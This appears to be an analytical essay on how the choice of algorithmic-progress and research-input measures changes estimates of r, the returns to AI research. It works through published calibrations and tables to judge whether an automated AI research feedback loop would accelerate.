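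A secret method can still show up in estimates based on whole models. If a lab publishes how much compute it used to train a model, outsiders can see that the model reached a given score with less compute, even if they don't know how. But labs often keep the compute secret too, and then neither the method nor the model enters the record. Improvements that labs made only for their largest models are especially likely to be missing, since outside researchers can't afford to rediscover them.

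## How far does r move when only the measure changes?

If research input triples every year, published rates of algorithmic progress give values of r from about 0.4 to 2.5. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but strong enough if it grows more than about sevenfold. However, sevenfold growth is hard to reconcile with how fast benchmark scores have risen, unless training compute has almost stopped growing.

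### Seven rates and one input

Each r in the table is the logarithm of a yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 3, the factor by which Cunningham and colleagues assume research input grows each year.

| Yearly gain | What the rate measures | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the scale of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, from models published between 2012 and 2023 | 1.00 |
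| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 6-fold | Compute needed for a given score on an index of 38 benchmarks | 1.63 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, Anson Ho's best guess | 2.10 |
| 16-fold | Compute needed to match an earlier model's score | 2.52 |

These estimates measure different quantities. The rates of 1.5 and 2.5 both come from Gundlach and colleagues and differ only in model size, but r more than doubles between them. The threefold rate covers only pretraining, while Ho's tenfold guess also includes everything after it. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements after pretraining are worth another threefold increase in compute each year, though Ho points out that the company gave no reasoning. Multiplying the two threefold gains gives a ninefold gain and an r of 2.0.

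The 3.5-fold rate comes from a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and it is unclear which stages of training it covers. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to the whole of training. Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter, lists the paper's estimate as 3-fold, mostly for pretraining, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 40-fold. The two versions give similar values of r but imply different things about the later stages of training. If 3.5-fold covers everything and pretraining alone improves threefold, the later stages add a factor of less than 1.2 a year.

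The uncertainty within one row can be as large as the spread between rows. Ho's 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold corresponds to r between 0.63 and 3.6.

Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, it rises much more slowly than the gain. Ho writes that replacing a threefold gain with a tenfold one should raise estimates of r "several-fold". With the same inputs, it raises them 2.1-fold (ln 10 / ln 3). Tripling r would take a 27-fold gain. Ho also notes that progress may have sped up when labs turned to post-training. If so, the tenfold rate doesn't apply to earlier years, and an r calculated from those years should rise by less than 2.1-fold.

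### The measures behind published values of r

Most researchers who have published values of r for AI began with either the 2.5-fold yearly gain for image recognition or the threefold yearly gain for language-model pretraining. The later steps in their calculations differ more.

| Estimate | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Training compute for image recognition, raised for post-training and new abilities | Authors of papers on computer vision | About 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed compute |
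| Forethought, August 2025 | The same starting point, converted into extra AI researchers | The same | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought, August 2025, appendix | The same starting point, converted into the efficiency of running models | The same | About 1 to 2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Training compute for language-model pretraining | Staff and AI chips | 1 |

In the March report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start with the r of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it for what a measure of training compute leaves out. They suggest that post-training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities might plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which compute stays constant. Of these figures, only the 1.4 comes from data on both progress and effort.

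Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the same 1.4 in August, then apply the chain of adjustments that raises r to 4 and lowers it to 1.2. They measure software in units of parallel labour, so a doubling is any improvement as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the same AI. These units suit the threshold of 1, but converting training efficiency into them takes two judgements. They begin with Epoch AI's doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency. They shorten it to six months to include post-training, and then to three because a more capable model is more useful than extra copies of an old one.

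If research input triples yearly, a doubling time of eight months gives an r of 0.95, six months gives 1.26, and three months gives 2.5. A three-month doubling time is a 16-fold yearly gain, which matches the last row of the first table only by coincidence. The table's figure is an observed fall in the compute needed to match older models, while Davidson and Houlden's is an estimate of how much more research a lab's AI could do.

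To see how much their estimate of r depends on valuing new abilities, they also estimate r from running efficiency alone. Using the Chinchilla scaling law, they estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times more efficient to run, so they lower their estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1. (In March, Eth and Davidson had expected the two kinds of efficiency to grow at similar rates. In OpenAI's image-recognition data, efficiency doubled every 15 months for running a model and every 16 months for training one.) They then raise the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as storing a model's internal numbers less precisely. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

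That conclusion looks too optimistic for a world with fixed compute, because the appendix makes only those two adjustments. The main estimate also includes three deductions that lower r from 4 to 1.2, and they don't depend on whether progress produces more efficient models or better ones. Together they multiply r by 0.3, which would lower the efficiency-only range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

The choice of measure also affects the headline probability. Davidson and Houlden draw r log-uniformly from a range that extends threefold on either side of their central estimate of 1.2, so about 58% of draws are above 1. If they had kept the 9-month doubling time instead of replacing it with a 16-month one, r before the last deduction would be 3 instead of 1.7, and the central estimate would be about 2.1. With the same threefold range, about 84% of draws would then be above 1.

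It would also change how fast progress accelerates. In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last one. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, and with r at 2.1, about 10% less. In both cases r then falls towards zero as software approaches its limits.

Some models, such as Epoch AI's economic simulation *GATE* (2025), let users set the returns to research investment themselves. But *GATE* treats algorithmic progress as a single dimension, and its developers acknowledge that this misses how improvements vary with the scale of compute. A user would have to choose between representing the 1.5-fold gain in small models and the 2.5-fold gain in the largest ones.

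### The same progress with different inputs

Changing the measure of effort also moves r, though usually by less. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways, first using the number of papers on language processing as the measure of effort. The whole 90% interval for that estimate was above 1, and the central estimate was higher than their estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning.

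In the second, they used data from OpenAI since late 2022. In natural logarithms, the company's compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its estimated share of research spending. Research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, which gives an r of 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

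Even extreme weights don't change this second estimate much. The value of r would be 1.3 with staff as the only input and 0.85 with compute as the only input. The higher value is about one and a half times the lower, whereas the highest r in the first table is nearly seven times the lowest. Similarly, in Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress removed about four times as much uncertainty as knowing the growth of research input.

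Both input measures leave out relevant research. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique used in the Transformer. Counting one lab's staff and chips misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill think including academics would slow measured input growth and raise r.

A large difference in input growth can still affect r more than the output rate does. Eth and Davidson also consider algorithms of all kinds, most of them outside AI. The median type became 28% more efficient each year on very large problems, while programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. They divide 28 by 7 to get an r of about 4, and using logarithmic growth rates gives 3.6. If research input had tripled every year, as it does in AI, r would have been 0.22 with the same 28% gain.

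Whether compute for experiments grows along with automated labour matters even more. Ho and Whitfill note that if AI multiplied research labour while this compute stayed constant, only the labour part of the input would grow. In the simplest model of this, they multiply r by labour's share, about a third, which puts all their estimates below 1. With OpenAI's inputs, even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would then give an r of about 0.7, and the gain would have to exceed thirtyfold to bring r back to 1. The model assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, so the reduction in r could be larger if it can't.

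### When the calibration reverses

The values of r in the first table give forecasts only when multiplied by the other two parts of loop strength. With r at 1 and a capability response of 6.5, Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% rise in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

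They estimated the actual response at about 9% a point, based on a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). The strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well below the threshold of 1.

The next table repeats their calculation with the other rates of efficiency gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength at 9% per point |
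|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41.7% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 18.4% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15.4% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13.5% | 0.64 |
| 6-fold | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 7-fold | 8.7% | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| 16-fold | 6.1% | 1.42 |

The conclusion reverses at about sevenfold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, which would mean the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more staff or chips, even though the engineers, models and index are the same.

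But the 9% figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is about 4% a point. With that smaller gain per point, the conclusion would reverse only at around fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho's range. The survey covered technical workers in general, though, so it may understate the gain inside an AI lab.

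Labour is also only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. If a 9% rise in staff productivity raises total research effort by a third as much, the response is about 3% per point, and efficiency would have to grow about 350-fold a year.

The other way to calculate the response is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by the value of a better system relative to more copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive a relative value of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study. If r is 1, a lab would have to spend at least 51% of its research budget on running AI, even with a relative value of 0.3. If r is 2.1, the minimum would be 24% with a relative value of 0.3 and 49% with 0.15. The 2023 study is old, and Cunningham and colleagues had to combine it with a separate study of different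 tasks and models.

### Can algorithms have improved that fast?

The calibration has a built-in check that makes the higher rates harder to accept. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and training compute affect capability in the same way, so together they have to account for the growth of the index:

yearly rise in ECI = 6.5 × (g_A + g_T)

Here g_A and g_T are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute in natural logarithms. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier analysis, it estimated about 15 points a year from April 2024. The table gives the equation's predicted rise for four rates of algorithmic progress.

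| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute flat | Compute doubling yearly | Compute growing fourfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.1 points | 11.6 points | 16.2 points |
| 7-fold | 12.6 points | 17.2 points | 21.7 points |
| 10-fold | 15.0 points | 19.5 points | 24.0 points |
| 16-fold | 18.0 points | 22.5 points | 27.0 points |

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency should have raised the index by at least 24 points a year, but it rose by only 14. A 14-point rise would mean that efficiency grew only 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year, which would put r between 0.5 and 0.7.

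The result is very different if training compute stopped growing. Efficiency would then have had to grow 8.6-fold to produce a 14-point rise, or tenfold to produce a 15-point rise. A sevenfold efficiency gain fits a 14-point rise only if compute grew no more than about 1.2-fold a year. Training compute seems to have grown little in the year before Ho's article, but the data since 2024 are scarce.

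For the earlier years, the equation implausibly implies that algorithms were getting worse. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024, but fourfold growth in compute should have raised it by 9 points even with no algorithmic progress. Leading labs may have increased compute more slowly than the long-run trend, and Epoch AI warns that its index is very uncertain before 2023. The figure of 6.5 is probably also too high. Cunningham and colleagues get it from a regression of the index on compute across models, so it includes some of the gains from newer algorithms.

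Comparing models built to the same recipe gives a lower figure. In the Rosetta Stone study by Ho, Denain and colleagues, multiplying the compute of a Llama model by 2.7 raised its capability by about 30% of what the best models gain in a year. If those models gain 14 points a year, this gain is about 4.3 points instead of 6.5. Compute grows fourfold a year, so efficiency must have grown about 6.6-fold to account for the rest of the 14 points, which gives an r of 1.7.

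A 6.6-fold gain is close to the sevenfold gain at which the conclusion reversed, but the loop's strength is only 1.7 × 0.087 × 4.3, or 0.64. The lower response of capability to compute raises the estimate of r and also makes each doubling of efficiency worth less. The calculation behind the reversal raised r without lowering the 6.5, so it overcounted the same progress.

The two uncertain quantities partly cancel because r × 6.5 is the number of index points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth of research input. The calculation can therefore skip algorithmic efficiency altogether:

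loop strength = (ECI points a year from algorithms × rise in research effort per point) / g_I

With research effort rising 8.7% a point and research input tripling yearly (a g_I of 1.10), algorithms would have to add about 12.7 points a year for the loop to accelerate, or about 90% of the observed 14 points. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have contributed equally to recent progress. If half the rise in the index came from software, the strength of the loop would be 0.55, almost exactly the original result.

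If training compute was flat and algorithms contributed all 14 points, loop strength would be 1.10. But "algorithms" would then include everything except training compute, such as data that labs bought and any reinforcement-learning compute missing from the count. Research input may also have grown more than threefold. If AI coding assistants made up 5% of OpenAI's research spending, research input would have grown about 4.5-fold, and loop strength would fall to 0.81.

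The index may also rise faster than the ability to do research. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much as the benchmarks suggest.

The other uncertainty is whether the response of research effort to capability is constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would then understate the current value. If the first 8 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next 8 provided the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent response would be about 12% a point, and algorithms would need to add only 9 points a year. With the lower figure of 4.3 and fourfold growth in compute, they add about 8 points a year.
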